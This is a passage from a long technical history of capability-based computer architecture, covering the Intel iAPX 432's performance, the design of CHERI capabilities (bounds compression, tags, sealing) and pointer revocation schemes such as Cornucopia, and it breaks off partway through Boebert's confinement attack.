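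3. The processor adds a capability for the whole domain, including the private part, and others for the procedure's constants and for returning to the caller. The context already has a capability for the area where the caller has left its arguments.
4. The procedure runs. It can use the module's private data, which its caller could not reach.

The operating system used the same mechanism, and the 432 had no privileged mode. A call took 300 microseconds on early prototypes because the processor had to allocate memory for each context. Preparing the contexts in advance reduced this to under 100 microseconds. Even after tuning, Hydra's calls had taken at least 200 times as long, though on much older hardware.

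The 432 built a new context for every call, even when one procedure called another in the same module and both could reach much the same objects. Programmers on the 432, unlike those on CAP, could not choose which procedures to protect.

### Where the time went

*Instruction Sets and Beyond* (Colwell, Hitchcock and colleagues, 1985) cites studies in which the 432 took 10 to 20 times as long as the VAX-11/780, a popular minicomputer, to run small test programs. The 432 was also about four times slower than Intel's 80286, a simpler and cheaper chip released a year later, according to The Chip Letter's *iAPX432*. Many people blamed the 432's slowness on its objects and capabilities.

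Robert Colwell tested this explanation for his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon. He used a simulator from Intel that showed what the processor did in every clock cycle, ran small benchmarks on it, and worked out how much time each feature of the design was costing. The first results, which Colwell and colleagues published in 1985, identified several causes:

- Intel's compiler for the language Ada hardly optimized its code. It recomputed values the program already had and made needless changes to the set of objects the program could address.
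- The processor had no registers for data and no data cache, so it had to go to memory constantly. Addresses and data shared 16 pins, and the standard development system had a slow bus. The processor spent 25 to 40 percent of its time waiting for memory.
- Every call was a protected call. Allowing unprotected calls where they were appropriate would have made one benchmark, Dhrystone, run 20 percent faster.
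- Instructions could be anywhere from 6 to 321 bits long and start at any bit. The processor spent 3 percent of its time waiting for the circuits that decoded them.

Colwell, Edward Gehringer and Douglas Jensen published the full analysis in 1988 as *Performance Effects of Architectural Complexity in the Intel 432*. They also simulated improvements that slightly better technology would have allowed, such as data registers, wider buses and a wider path for the internal instructions that one processor chip sent to the other. The Chip Letter quotes their estimates for the compiler and the hardware, and Smotherman, in *Intel 432 (1975-1985)*, summarizes what they found for object orientation:

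| Cause | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| **Poor code from the compiler** | 25–35% of potential throughput lost |
| **No constants inside instructions, and instructions that start at any bit** | another 5–10% lost |
| **Narrow buses, no data registers and similar limits** | performance another 35–45% higher without them |
| **The 432's style of object orientation** | a slowdown of two to three times, even with the other problems fixed |

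If the first two losses add together and the third improvement multiplies the result, fixing all three would have made the 432 about 1.9 to 2.6 times as fast. That is roughly equal to the slowdown that remained, so object orientation was the largest single item in the table. But it can't explain most of the gap with the VAX, because a machine 10 times slower than the VAX would still be more than three times slower after a threefold speedup.

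In messages from 1995 that Smotherman reproduces, Colwell put his conclusion more strongly, writing that the 432 "wasn't slow because it was object-oriented" but because Intel had got some basic things wrong. He also rejected a popular explanation that blamed the four-entry address cache. When the cache lacked the right entry, the processor had to go through seven levels of tables, which the computer designer Gordon Bell thought would obviously cripple it. Colwell's simulations showed no such effect. The lack of data and instruction caches mattered more.

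Cantrill's *Revisiting the Intel 432* accepts Colwell's measurements but disputes the separation between the ideas and their execution. Cantrill argues that the object model took up space on the chips and that Intel gave up registers and caches to make room for it. In reply to a similar suggestion about the address cache, Colwell said he had no evidence that Intel had shrunk it for lack of space, but that does not settle whether lack of space explains the other missing parts. A transistor used for protection was certainly not available for a cache. System/38, which did not have to fit on two chips, typically had 128 or 256 entries in its address-translation cache.

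The compiler's share is also partly tied to protection. Cantrill points out that the compiler put every function in its own environment, so each call changed the whole set of objects the program could address. A better compiler would have avoided many of these changes, but a conventional processor would not have needed one because it had no environments to change.

Colwell's benchmarks also left out the large systems of cooperating processes that Intel had designed the 432 for, because the simulator was too unwieldy for large programs. The small benchmarks showed the design's overhead but not the benefit of its built-in instructions for sending messages between processes, which Colwell and colleagues note were much faster than the same operations in software.

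More recent evidence doesn't change this assessment much. Hackaday's *Just How Bad Was The Intel IAPX432?* (2026) reports that a hobbyist called MarkTheQuasiEngineer built a new computer around the two processor chips and ran a benchmark, which suggested that the 432 did not wholly deserve its reputation. In a forum discussion of the same title, posted by spc476, David Chisnall, a CHERI developer who knew the 432 mostly second hand, objected that the benchmark calculated pi, which is almost all arithmetic and involves no memory management. Such a program would be a poor test of the overhead of capabilities.

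### What the customer had to change

The commercial results differed even more than the designs. Intel expected to sell 10,000 432 chip sets in the first year, according to a magazine report cited by The Chip Letter. By 1983, universities and customers had just over 100 systems, by Levy's count. Intel admitted spending about $25 million on the project, and other estimates reach $100 million.

The 432 could not run programs for Intel's earlier chips. To develop software without the basic evaluation kit, a buyer needed a $30,000 Ada compiler, a VAX or an IBM mainframe to run it on, a $50,000 hardware link and a $4,250 board. Levy also blamed overzealous marketing, which began before the chips and their software were ready.

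IBM asked much less of its customers. A company moving from the older System/3 got tools to convert its programs and could keep writing in familiar business languages. IBM supplied the processor, the microcode, the operating system and the compilers, about 1.3 million lines of code in all, so customers' programs seldom had to deal with capabilities directly. COBOL and RPG programs rarely needed to do arithmetic on addresses, so few customers would have noticed that the machine restricted it.

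Intel also supplied the compiler and the operating system for the 432, but control over the software was not enough. It still needed other companies to build computers around the chips and write applications in a new language, and those companies could buy Intel's conventional processors instead. IBM sold a complete business computer, so its customers did not have to want capabilities, or even know about them, for the machine to succeed.

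For the same reason, System/38's sales are weak evidence that customers valued the protection. Nor do they show that the protection slowed the machine only slightly, because Levy gives no measurements of its speed, and he thought its first applications did not test the design very hard. IBM did establish that tagged capabilities could work in a commercial product, on disk as well as in memory.

Intel later adopted tags too. *Disabling tag bit recognition and allowing privileged operations to occur* (Lai, 1991), a patent assigned to Intel, describes a memory with one tag bit for every word. The tags let a program keep capabilities and data side by side, as on System/38 and CHERI, without dividing each segment in half.

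## How a CHERI capability works

The Plessey 250, CAP and the iAPX 432 kept each object's address and length in a table. A CHERI capability contains both, so the processor can check an access without looking them up. Programs use capabilities as their pointers and keep them in registers and in memory among their other data. A hidden tag marks genuine capabilities, as on System/38, but each CHERI pointer also has its own bounds. A program can therefore have one pointer to an entire array and another to only its third element.

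A capability for an eight-byte field is the same size as one for a gigabyte of memory, and the system does not need to create or remove a table entry for either. But every pointer on a 64-bit processor grows from 64 bits to 128.

### Earlier pointers with built-in bounds

CHERI's present format draws on two other designs. One is the "guarded pointer", which Carter, Keckler and Dally described in *Hardware Support for Fast Capability-based Addressing* (1994) for the M-Machine, a research computer at MIT. The M-Machine's processors could switch between programs on every clock cycle, which left no time to load new protection tables. Carter and colleagues also thought that the two levels of translation on System/38 and the 432 had kept capabilities from being widely used.

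A guarded pointer consists of a tag and 64 bits, of which 54 hold the address, four the permissions and six the length of the segment. Six bits are enough because each segment's length in bytes is a power of two and its start address is a multiple of that length. If the length field contains 6, the segment is 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 bytes long, and the processor finds its start by replacing the last six bits of the address with zeros.

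These rules kept the hardware simple but made the protection coarse. A 40-byte object needs a 64-byte segment, so a program can overrun the object by 24 bytes without causing an error. The M-Machine also raised an exception, which interrupts the program, as soon as arithmetic took a pointer out of its segment. C programs sometimes move a pointer outside an array and back before using it, and the M-Machine would have stopped them. A program in privileged mode could turn any integer into a pointer, so the protection depended on the privileged code being correct.

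*Low-Fat Pointers* (Kwon, Dhawan and colleagues, 2013) describes pointers with finer bounds. Each pointer records the blocks of memory where its object starts and ends, using blocks of 1, 2, 4 or more bytes depending on the object's size. With six bits for each block number, the bounds can be exact for any object of up to 63 bytes.

*CHERI Concentrate* (Woodruff, Joannou and colleagues, 2019), which describes CHERI's own compression method, lists the shortcomings of low-fat pointers. They left only 46 bits for the address and, like guarded pointers, could not go out of bounds even briefly. They also ran on a special instruction set without address translation or exceptions, so nobody had tried them with ordinary compiled programs under an operating system. CHERI could already run such programs in 2013, but its capabilities took 256 bits each.

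### The 128 bits and the tag

RISC-V International, the body behind the open RISC-V instruction set, is turning CHERI into a standard. For 64-bit processors, the draft specification from RISC-V International (2024) divides a capability like this:

| Field | Bits | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| **Address** | 64 | where the pointer currently points |
| **Bounds** | 27 | the lowest and highest addresses it can reach, in compressed form |
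| **Permissions** | 12 | eight bits for the hardware and four that software can define |
| **Object type** | 1 | whether the capability is sealed |
| **Mode and spare bits** | 24 | one bit for running older code, the rest mostly unused |
| **Tag** | 1, stored separately | whether the capability is valid |

The draft was still at version 0.9.9 in August 2026, when the organization published RISC-V International's *Release with small clarifications following v0.9.9-ar20260707* (2026).

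The permissions include reading, writing and executing, as on the older machines. Loading or storing valid capabilities requires a separate permission, so a program can be given access to a text buffer without being able to load or store pointers there. If a capability lacks another permission, any capability loaded through it loses its permission to write. A program can therefore share a whole tree as read-only, without copying it, by removing both this permission and the permission to write from a pointer to the root.

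The program counter, the register that holds the address of the current instruction, is also a capability. Before the processor executes an instruction, it checks that this capability is valid and unsealed, includes permission to execute, and covers every byte of the instruction.

Each register that can hold a capability has a tag, and so does each 16-byte unit of memory. Software can read a tag but has no instruction that simply turns one on. As on System/38, an ordinary store to any byte in a unit turns off the unit's tag. A valid capability must start at an address divisible by 16, so it fills exactly one unit and needs only one tag, whereas a System/38 pointer needed four.

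Commercial memory chips have no place for these tags. *An Introduction to CHERI* (Watson, Moore and colleagues, 2019) explains that the CHERI prototypes set aside a small part of ordinary memory for a table of tags. A controller beside the memory reads and updates this table, which programs cannot address. One tag for every 128 bits takes up less than 1 percent of memory, which partly answers Wilkes and Needham's worry that tags would make every word longer.

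The first version of the table added a lot of memory traffic. Watson and colleagues reduced this traffic by adding a second level, in which one bit records whether a whole region contains any capabilities. Photographs, video and most files contain none, so the controller can check only the upper level for these. A CHERI machine does have a table in memory, but the table holds only tags, and the bounds and permissions are stored in the pointer itself.

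### Where capabilities come from

Two rules determine which capabilities a program can have. Provenance requires every valid capability to come from another valid capability, through an instruction designed for the purpose. Monotonicity prevents the new capability from having wider bounds or more permissions than the one it came from.

When the processor starts, it clears all the tags in memory and gives the first software root capabilities, which together cover everything. The firmware derives capabilities for the boot loader, the boot loader for the operating system, and the operating system for each application. Each can pass on less access than it has. The operating system can reach far more memory than an application only because it holds wider capabilities. Unlike a privileged program on the M-Machine, it cannot make a valid pointer from an integer alone.

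The same method works inside a program. A memory allocator keeps a capability for the whole area it manages and gives out narrower ones for individual blocks. Many allocators store their own records just before or after each block. On CHERI, the program's pointer to a block does not cover those records, so the allocator reaches them through its wider capability.

Watson and colleagues also state that the set of capabilities a piece of code can reach cannot grow until it hands control to another domain, no matter what sequence of instructions it runs. This set includes capabilities the code could load from memory, and any it could load through those. Sealed capabilities and exceptions can make new rights available, but only as control passes to code at a protected entry point.

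### Forty bytes, eight bytes and a forgery

Suppose a program asks for 40 bytes, and the allocator returns a capability for addresses 20,000 to 20,039. One routine needs to read an eight-byte number in the middle of the block, so the program makes a narrower capability for it:

1. The program copies the capability, moves the copy's address to 20,016 and sets its bounds to eight bytes from there. It then removes the permission to write. The copy stays valid because it has fewer rights than the original.
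2. The routine reads eight bytes at 20,016. The processor checks the tag, the seal and the permission to read, and makes sure that all eight bytes are within the bounds. The read succeeds.
3. The routine adds 8 to the pointer and tries to read the next number. The addition succeeds, because a pointer may be out of bounds as long as nobody uses it. The read fails, and the processor raises an exception.

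The routine could instead try to get the other 32 bytes back. If it asks for bounds of 20,000 to 20,039, the result has no tag, since the narrow capability does not cover that range. So it tries forgery:

4. The routine stores its capability at address 30,000, in its own memory. The 16 bytes there now have their tag on.
5. With ordinary store instructions, it overwrites those bytes with the exact pattern of the program's original capability. The first of these stores turns the tag off.
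6. The routine loads the 16 bytes back into a register and tries to write through them. The processor finds no tag and raises an exception.

| Capability | Tag | Address | Bounds | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **From the allocator** | on | 20,000 | 20,000–20,039 | read, write |
| **Narrow copy** | on | 20,016 | 20,016–20,023 | read |
| **Narrow copy after adding 8** | on | 20,024 | 20,016–20,023 | read |
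| **Forgery** | off | 20,000 | 20,000–20,039 | read, write |

The forgery differs from the first capability only in its tag, so the protection does not depend on a secret number that could be guessed or leaked. Legitimate programs can still copy pointers in bulk because C's standard memory-copying function uses the capability instructions, which copy the tags too.

Each CHERI instruction requires either a capability or an integer, and the tag never determines which. The instruction in step 6 therefore doesn't use the untagged bytes as an ordinary integer address, as it might in a different design. This rule is part of what Watson and colleagues mean by intentional use.

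The same principle helps with system calls, which programs use to request services from the operating system. To read from a file, a program passes a capability for the buffer that should receive the data. The operating system could reach all of the program's memory through its own capabilities, but it cannot overrun the buffer if it writes through the capability it was given. Hardy's compiler needed the same separation between its own authority and its user's.

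### Fitting two bounds into 27 bits

The two bounds would take up 128 bits by themselves if stored in full. But a pointer is usually inside its object or close to it, so the leading bits of the bounds nearly always match those of the address. CHERI stores only the bits that differ. For large objects it also leaves out the last few bits, so the bounds must be multiples of a power of two.

The method resembles floating-point notation, which stores a limited number of digits and an exponent that gives their scale. It follows from the decoding rules of RISC-V International that bounds are exact for any object shorter than 4,096 bytes. For a longer object, let 2<sup>k</sup> be the largest power of two that is no greater than its length. Both bounds must then be multiples of 2<sup>k−9</sup>:

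| Length of the object | Bounds must be multiples of |
|---|---|
| **up to 4,095 bytes** | 1 byte |
| **4,096 to 8,191 bytes** | 8 bytes |
| **8,192 to 16,383 bytes** | 16 bytes |
| **524,288 to 1,048,575 bytes** | 1,024 bytes |
| **1 MiB to just under 2 MiB** | 2,048 bytes |
| **1 GiB to just under 2 GiB** | 2 MiB |

An array of 1,000,000 bytes falls in the fourth row, so its bounds must be multiples of 1,024. If the allocator puts the array at address 5,000,016, it ends just before 6,000,016, and neither address is a multiple of 1,024. The closest bounds that contain the array are 4,999,168 and 6,000,640. A capability with those bounds would also reach 848 bytes before the array and 624 bytes after it, so an overrun could damage any other objects there.

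The allocator can prevent this by starting the array at 5,000,192, the next multiple of 1,024, and leaving the 448 bytes after it empty. The capability then covers 1,000,448 bytes, less than 0.05 percent more than the program requested. The draft includes an instruction that computes the alignment and length an object needs. When bounds cannot be encoded exactly, software can use either an instruction that rounds them outward, though never beyond the bounds of the original capability, or one that returns a capability with no tag.

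To see how the processor recovers the bounds, suppose the pointer has moved to 5,400,000, somewhere inside the array:

1. The exponent is 7, so the capability counts in units of 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 bytes. Each bound is a 14-bit number of these units, which can span 16,384 × 128 = 2,097,152 bytes.
2. The processor rounds the address down to a multiple of 2,097,152, which gives 4,194,304.
3. The number for the lower bound is 6,296. The processor adds 6,296 × 128 and gets 5,000,192.
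4. The number for the upper bound is 14,112. The processor adds 14,112 × 128 and gets 6,000,640, the first address past the end.

The hardware carries out these steps by replacing some of the bits in the address. If an object crosses a multiple of 2,097,152, the processor may also have to add or subtract 2,097,152. It compares a few bits to determine whether either is needed.

The format saves space in two more ways. The exponent is as small as possible, so the first bit of the length is always 1, and the processor can work out the top two bits of the upper bound instead of storing them. In large objects, the last three bits of both numbers are always zero, so the format stores the exponent in those six bits. The bounds therefore need 14 bits for the lower bound, 12 for the upper bound and one more to show whether an exponent is present.

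Because the processor uses the pointer's address to work out the compressed bounds, moving the pointer too far would change them. The hardware checks for this whenever a program does arithmetic on a pointer, and clears the tag if the bounds would change. The pointer in this example can go 524,288 bytes below the array, and at least as far above it, before the tag is cleared. Pointers to small objects can go at least 4,096 bytes out of bounds.

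Woodruff and colleagues tested whether programs need to move pointers out of bounds by temporarily forbidding it, and several programs stopped working. One cause was zlib, a compression library that many other programs use. It takes a pointer to an array of 31 two-byte numbers and subtracts 257 from it, which moves the pointer to 514 bytes before the start of the array. Later it adds an index greater than 257, so the access itself is inside the array. On the M-Machine, or with low-fat pointers, the subtraction alone would have made the pointer unusable.

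Different processors can use different formats. The 128-bit format that Woodruff and colleagues published used 41 bits for bounds and could have represented the million-byte array exactly, even at its first address. The current draft reserves more bits for future extensions. On 32-bit processors, a capability has only 64 bits in total. One format for small devices gives up almost all the room for pointers to stray out of bounds so that it can keep the bounds of small objects precise.

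### Sealing

Sometimes a program should be able to keep a capability and pass it on, but not use it. For example, a library might give a program a pointer to the library's private record of a network connection and expect the program to pass the pointer back with each request. If the pointer were an ordinary capability, the program could read or change the record.

Sealing prevents this. A sealed capability keeps its address, bounds and permissions, but the processor blocks any access to memory through it and clears the tag if a program tries to change it. In the research versions of CHERI, a capability can be sealed with one of many object types, and software needs specific authority to seal or unseal with a given type. If the library used its own type, any valid capability of that type would be one it had issued.

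CHERI also uses sealing to let one piece of code call another that has different rights. The caller holds two capabilities sealed with the same type, one for the called code's instructions and one for its private data, but cannot use either directly. A special instruction checks that the types match, unseals both capabilities and jumps to the code. The called code can then access data that its caller cannot, much as CAP's protected procedures could.

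A sealed entry capability, or sentry, is simpler. Its holder can use it only to jump to one address. The jump unseals the capability and puts it in the program counter. With an ordinary capability for a function's code, a caller could skip the instructions at the start that check its request. A sentry forces the caller to start where the function's author intended. The M-Machine had "enter pointers" for the same purpose. Carter and colleagues showed how a procedure could find its private data through pointers stored next to its code. A caller with only an enter pointer could not read those stored pointers.

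The RISC-V draft keeps the sentry but defers most other kinds of sealing. The type field in its 64-bit format has one bit, enough to distinguish an unsealed capability from a sentry. The processor can also seal a function's return address so that the function cannot alter it. An extension for sealing with other types is still experimental, and the 64-bit format does not yet assign the permissions that extension needs. For now, software can use a sealed capability as a token and unseal it by presenting an unsealed capability with at least the same rights.

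### Running old code beside new

In pure-capability code, the compiler turns every pointer into a capability, including those that never appear in the source code, such as return addresses and the links between a program and its libraries. In hybrid code, only the pointers the programmer marks become capabilities, and the rest remain ordinary 64-bit addresses.

An ordinary address has no bounds or tag to check, so CHERI provides a register called the default data capability. When an older instruction loads or stores at an integer address, the processor checks the address against this capability. The operating system can set the capability to cover all of a program's memory, so that the program runs much as it did before, or narrow it to keep an old library inside one region. The program counter is also a capability, and old code can jump only to addresses that it covers.

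The default data capability lets old programs run on CHERI, but it reintroduces the problem that capabilities were supposed to solve. If an attacker corrupts an ordinary pointer in hybrid code, the pointer can still reach everything the default capability covers. The instruction also does not specify which capability authorizes the access. *Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions* (Watson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges that this compromises the principle of intentional use. Hardy's warning about mixing capabilities with older mechanisms therefore applies to hybrid code, but pure-capability code does not need the default capability.

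RISC-V and Arm have many forms of load and store, and a second set for capabilities would use up scarce instruction encodings, the bit patterns that tell a processor what to do. On CHERI versions of these processors, the same encoding can therefore mean a load through an ordinary address or a load through a capability, depending on a mode that software can switch.

CHERI keeps the memory management unit (MMU). The address and bounds in a capability are normally virtual addresses, the addresses that a program uses. The processor checks the capability, the MMU checks the page, and an access must pass both checks. The operating system can still move pages between memory and disk, and give each process its own address space, without changing any capabilities.

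Because a capability contains a virtual address, it is meaningful only in the address space it was made for. If one process passed a capability to another, the same address might refer to different memory. The operating system therefore has to control such transfers, and page tables on CHERI machines can record whether a page may hold valid capabilities. The M-Machine avoided this problem by putting every process in one shared address space, as System/38 had, but CHERI's designers wanted to keep existing operating systems, and a shared address space would have required a different kind.

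### What the designers tried and dropped

CHERI began in 2010 under CRASH, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. DARPA asked researchers what they would change about computing to improve security if they could change anything. The CHERI team drew on earlier capability systems, and its members had discussed one of them, CAP, with David Wheeler, who helped build it. According to a 2025 retrospective by CHERIoT, a project that adapts CHERI to microcontrollers, CHERI was in some ways the programme's least ambitious project because its designers cared so much about existing software.

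The first version of CHERI was less compatible with C than its designers had hoped. A capability had a lower and an upper bound but no separate address, so a program could move a pointer forward only by raising its lower bound. It could not then move the pointer back, because monotonicity does not allow bounds to widen. Programs often had to store the pointer's position as a separate number. Around 2014 the designers added this position to the capability itself, which made it possible to compile C with every pointer as a capability.

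At first, programs saw the position as an offset from the start of the object rather than as an address. A C program that converted a pointer to the first byte of any object to an integer would get 0. The developer who proposed this hoped it would let the system move objects in memory and update all the pointers to them, which is normally impossible in C. A student, Munraj Vadera, built a working memory manager that did this.

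Larger programs ran into problems when the compiler converted pointers to offsets. Many programs convert pointers to integers to sort objects or spread them across a hash table, which stores each item in a position set by a number computed from it. With offsets, some hash tables put every object in the same place and became extremely slow. Offsets also caused subtle bugs in programs that acquired locks in order of address to keep two threads from blocking each other. Two of the developers, Alex Richardson and Jessica Clarke, changed the compiler to use addresses instead. The M-Machine's designers had also proposed converting pointers to offsets, but the problems became clear only with large bodies of ordinary C code.

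The next obstacle was the size of capabilities. The early 256-bit format had plenty of spare bits for experiments, but it made pointers four times as large as ordinary ones. Joannou's *High-performance memory safety* describes the extra demand this put on memory bandwidth and caches. The CHERIoT retrospective says that doubling the size of pointers was already hard to sell and quadrupling it would have been impossible. The team began publishing work on 128-bit capabilities in 2015, and had dropped the uncompressed 256-bit format from its specification by version 8.

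The designers also gave up separate registers for capabilities. They had built the prototype on the MIPS instruction set, which reserved encodings for add-on units called coprocessors, so they gave capabilities their own registers, like those for floating-point numbers. The separate registers made processors larger and complicated the conventions for passing arguments between functions, with no real benefit. Version 9 of the specification, published in 2023, requires the ordinary registers to be wide enough for capabilities and drops MIPS in favour of RISC-V.

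Version 9 took two further changes from Arm's Morello. Earlier CHERI processors raised an exception as soon as a program tried to widen a capability, whereas newer ones return a result with no tag. The older behaviour makes mistakes easier to find, because the program stops where the mistake occurs rather than when it later tries to use the pointer. But fast processors execute instructions out of order, and doing so is simpler if few instructions can raise exceptions that depend on their data. The other change is to the default data capability. It used to relocate old code as well as confine it, because the processor added the capability's starting address to every integer address. That addition could slow down every load and store, so by default the processor now only checks the address against the capability.

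Temporal safety came later than most of the design. The team's main 2015 paper did not cover it, and Cornucopia, the first method to work well on large programs, appeared in 2020.

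## Taking access back and confining programs

Whoever holds a capability can use it and, on most capability machines, copy it and pass it on. Critics have long objected that an owner who wants to withdraw access may be unable to find all the copies, and that a program trusted with secrets may be able to leak them.

### A link that the owner can cut

*Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems* (Redell, 1974), a doctoral thesis supervised by Robert Fabry, examined how to withdraw access. Redell expected users of large shared computers to rent programs and data to one another, and some renters to be late in paying. Sending a late payer a weaker capability would not reduce their access, because they could keep using the old one.

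The obvious ways to take back access were too crude. The system could give the object a new identifier, but that would cancel everybody's access. It could make capabilities impossible to copy, but then a program could not pass them to a procedure as arguments. Or it could stop all other work and search every program's memory for copies, which Redell considered impractical.

Redell preferred to put a small intermediate object, a link segment, between the renter and the data:

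1. The owner creates the link segment and stores a capability for the data in it, with only the rights the renter should have.
2. The owner gives the renter an "indirect" capability, which points to the link.
3. When the renter reads the data, the system follows the indirect capability to the link and uses the capability stored there. The renter never gets a copy of that one.
4. To withdraw access, the owner removes rights from the stored capability or destroys the link. Every copy of the renter's capability is then useless, wherever it has gone.

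A program that has been given access to data can pass it on through a second link, and then either that program or the data's owner can revoke the recipient's access. But the system has to follow the whole chain of links at every access. Fast hardware could cache recently used chains, but any store instruction might have changed one of the links, so the cached copy could be out of date. Redell therefore proposed building revocation into the base of the system, which would record which capabilities were derived from which. Removing a right from one capability would also remove it from every capability derived from it.

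Few builders took up the idea. *Issues in Capability-Based Architectures*, the closing chapter of Levy's book, suggests that the overhead may have deterred them, but that more probably they cared less about security than about sharing.

As late as 2001, some researchers described revocation in capability systems as infeasible. Miller, Yee and Shapiro replied in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003) with a version of Redell's link made from ordinary programs. In their example, Alice wants to give Bob temporary access to Carol, so she creates a forwarder that relays Bob's messages to Carol, and she keeps the means of switching it off. When she switches it off, Bob's capability for the forwarder remains valid, but his messages no longer reach Carol through it.

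A forwarder answers the objection for services that programs reach by sending messages, such as a printer or a file system, because one more message makes little difference. It doesn't help much with memory. A program may read memory millions of times a second, and calling a forwarder each time would take far longer than the read itself.

### Searching memory for old pointers

CHERI's designers left out tables and links so that a program could use a pointer without looking anything up. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that this makes temporal safety harder. *Cornucopia* (Filardo, Gutstein and colleagues, 2020) defends the choice. It argues that programs use capabilities far more often than they revoke them, so the extra work should go into revocation.

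Cornucopia uses a method close to the search that Redell had dismissed. Tags make such a search harder because they allow capabilities to be anywhere in memory, which is why Wilkes and Needham had rejected tags for CAP, but they also make it easier because they show exactly which words are capabilities. Cornucopia reduces the work by revoking many capabilities in one pass and by skipping pages that have never held any.

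Consider again the program that freed `note`, allocated `key` and then printed a password through the old pointer. With Cornucopia, this happens instead:

1. When the program frees `note`, the allocator puts the 16-byte block in quarantine. It also sets the block's bit in a bitmap that has one bit for every 16 bytes of address space.
2. The program asks for memory for `key` and gets a different block. Printing `note` at this point still works, but it shows the old contents of the freed block and not the password.
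3. When a quarter of the heap (the memory that the allocator manages) is in quarantine, the operating system sweeps the program's memory. For each capability it finds, it looks up the bit for the capability's lower bound, since the address itself may be out of bounds. The bit for `note` is set, so the system clears the pointer's tag.
4. The system also checks the processor's registers and any pointers that the kernel is keeping for the program. The allocator can then reuse the block. If the program tries to use `note` again, the processor raises an exception.

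Cornucopia prevents use after reallocation, but not every use after free. Filardo and colleagues argue that this is enough, because an attacker gains little from a freed block until something else occupies it.

The sweep does less work than a garbage collector because the program has already freed the objects it is finished with. A garbage collector has to follow pointers through memory to find out which objects the program can still reach.

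To measure the overhead, Filardo and colleagues ran eight programs from SPEC CPU2006, a standard set of benchmarks, on a prototype CHERI processor. When the program had to wait for each sweep, running time rose by 5.8 percent on average. When a second processor core did most of the sweeping, the average increase was 1.9 percent. The worst case was omnetpp, a network simulator, where the second core reduced the increase from 26.2 to 8.9 percent. These figures compare Cornucopia with CHERI programs that already had spatial safety, and the lower ones exclude the second core's work. The quarantine raised peak memory use by about a third.

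The team also ran 1,211 small test programs, each containing a deliberate use after free or double free. With the quarantine reduced to nothing, so that every call to `free` started a sweep, Cornucopia stopped all of them. When the team booted a whole operating system with the same setting, they found real bugs in two standard Unix programs, `sh` and `cron`.

Cornucopia's main weakness was its pauses. A program could store a stale pointer on a page that the sweep had already checked, so Cornucopia had to stop the program at the end of the sweep and check every page that had received capabilities in the meantime. With large programs on the slow prototype, this could take seconds.

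### Shorter pauses on Morello

*Cornucopia Reloaded* (Filardo, Gutstein and colleagues, 2024) removed most of this pause by checking capabilities when a program loads them. Arm added a feature to Morello for this purpose. Each page and each processor core has a "generation" bit. If the two bits differ, loading a valid capability from the page interrupts the program.

1. The system briefly stops the program, checks its registers and the pointers that the kernel holds, and flips the bit in each core. Every page is now out of date.
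2. The program resumes. The first time it loads a capability from an out-of-date page, the processor interrupts it. The system sweeps that page, updates its bit and lets the load continue.
3. Meanwhile, a background thread sweeps the remaining pages.

The program can no longer load a pointer that this sweep is meant to revoke, so it cannot store one on a page that is already clean. The system therefore doesn't need to check any page twice.

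The team compared Reloaded with a new version of Cornucopia written for Morello. Besides SPEC programs, they tested the PostgreSQL database and gRPC, a system that programs use to call one another over a network:

| Measurement | Cornucopia | Reloaded |
|---|---|---|
| **Extra running time, xalancbmk (XML processing)** | 29.7% | 29.4% |
| **Extra running time, omnetpp** | 24.8% | 23.1% |
| **Extra memory traffic, xalancbmk** | 68% | 60% |
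| **Typical pause, PostgreSQL** | 6.2 ms | tens of microseconds |
| **Delay of 99th-percentile transaction beyond the median, PostgreSQL** | just under 10 ms | 5.4 ms |
| **Throughput lost, gRPC** | 12.9% | 12.8% |

Reloaded nearly eliminated the pauses but hardly changed the total overhead. The two SPEC programs in the table were the worst cases, and two others never freed enough memory to start a sweep. The overhead depends mostly on how quickly a program frees memory relative to the size of its heap. During one run, xalancbmk put about 67 GiB through quarantine with an average heap of 625 MiB, and Reloaded swept its memory 426 times. The PostgreSQL process had a much smaller heap and needed almost 15 sweeps a second.

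The slowdowns were larger than those of 2020, but the processor and much of the software had changed, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Reloaded also didn't prevent every long delay. With either method, the slowest 0.1 percent of gRPC requests took nearly ten times as long as without revocation. The team suspected that the sweeping thread was competing with the program for the processor, and that the allocator was making the program wait when the quarantine became too full.

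CheriBSD's *Userlevel heap temporal memory safety (experimental)* describes the method as part of release 23.11 of CheriBSD, which adapts the FreeBSD operating system to CHERI. Kurd (2026) reports in *MMU based revocation* that Codasip was porting the method to Linux on RISC-V in April 2026.

### Checking every load

CHERIoT's processors are small enough to use a simpler method. Whenever a program loads a capability, the processor looks up its bit in the bitmap and clears the capability's tag if the block it points to is in quarantine. A program therefore loses access to an object as soon as the object is freed. In the example above, printing `note` would fail at step 2.

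This requires the bitmap to be in fast memory next to the processor, and on a large machine it would be too big for that. The sweep is also quick on a small chip. Filardo and colleagues report that a dedicated circuit running at only 20 MHz can check the demonstration system's 512 KiB of memory in just over three milliseconds.

Designers are trying to bring the same immediate protection to larger processors. One proposal combines CHERI with memory colouring, which gives each block of memory and each pointer to it a matching number. The allocator would change the block's number when the program freed it, so old pointers would stop working at once. A sweep would be needed only when a block ran out of numbers. *CHERIoT* cites an estimate by experienced processor designers that this would reduce the overhead of temporal safety to under 2 percent, but the underlying work was still unpublished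 in 2025. *PoisonCap* proposes a special "poison" capability format that would also catch uses of freed memory before it is reallocated.

All these methods cancel every pointer to a block at once, which is what a memory allocator needs. They can't cut off one renter and leave the others alone, as Redell's owner wanted. CHERI does not record who passed a capability to whom, and two copies of a capability look the same. A CHERI program that needs selective revocation still has to use an intermediate object.

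### Secrets and the programs that handle them

In 1973 Butler Lampson described the confinement problem. Suppose a customer gives confidential figures to a tax program that someone else wrote. The customer wants to be sure that the program cannot keep the figures or send them to its author. The program might write them to a file or pass them to another program. It might also use what Lampson called a covert channel, such as making the computer alternately busy and idle in a pattern that another program can detect.

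Access is easier to confine than information because, as Redell noted, a covert channel can carry information but not access. A program could signal every bit of a capability through such a channel, but the receiver would have only a number that it could not use as a capability.

Earl Boebert of Honeywell argued in 1984 that an ordinary capability machine could not even enforce a basic rule of military secrecy. Under this rule, a program that handles secrets may read public files but may not write to them. Boebert's attack uses two cooperating programs, one public and one secret:

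1. The public program has a capability to read and write a public segment. It stores a copy of this capability in the segment itself.
2. The secret program may only read the segment. It reads the stored capability and now has permission to write there.
3. It writes the secret into the segment, and the public program reads it.

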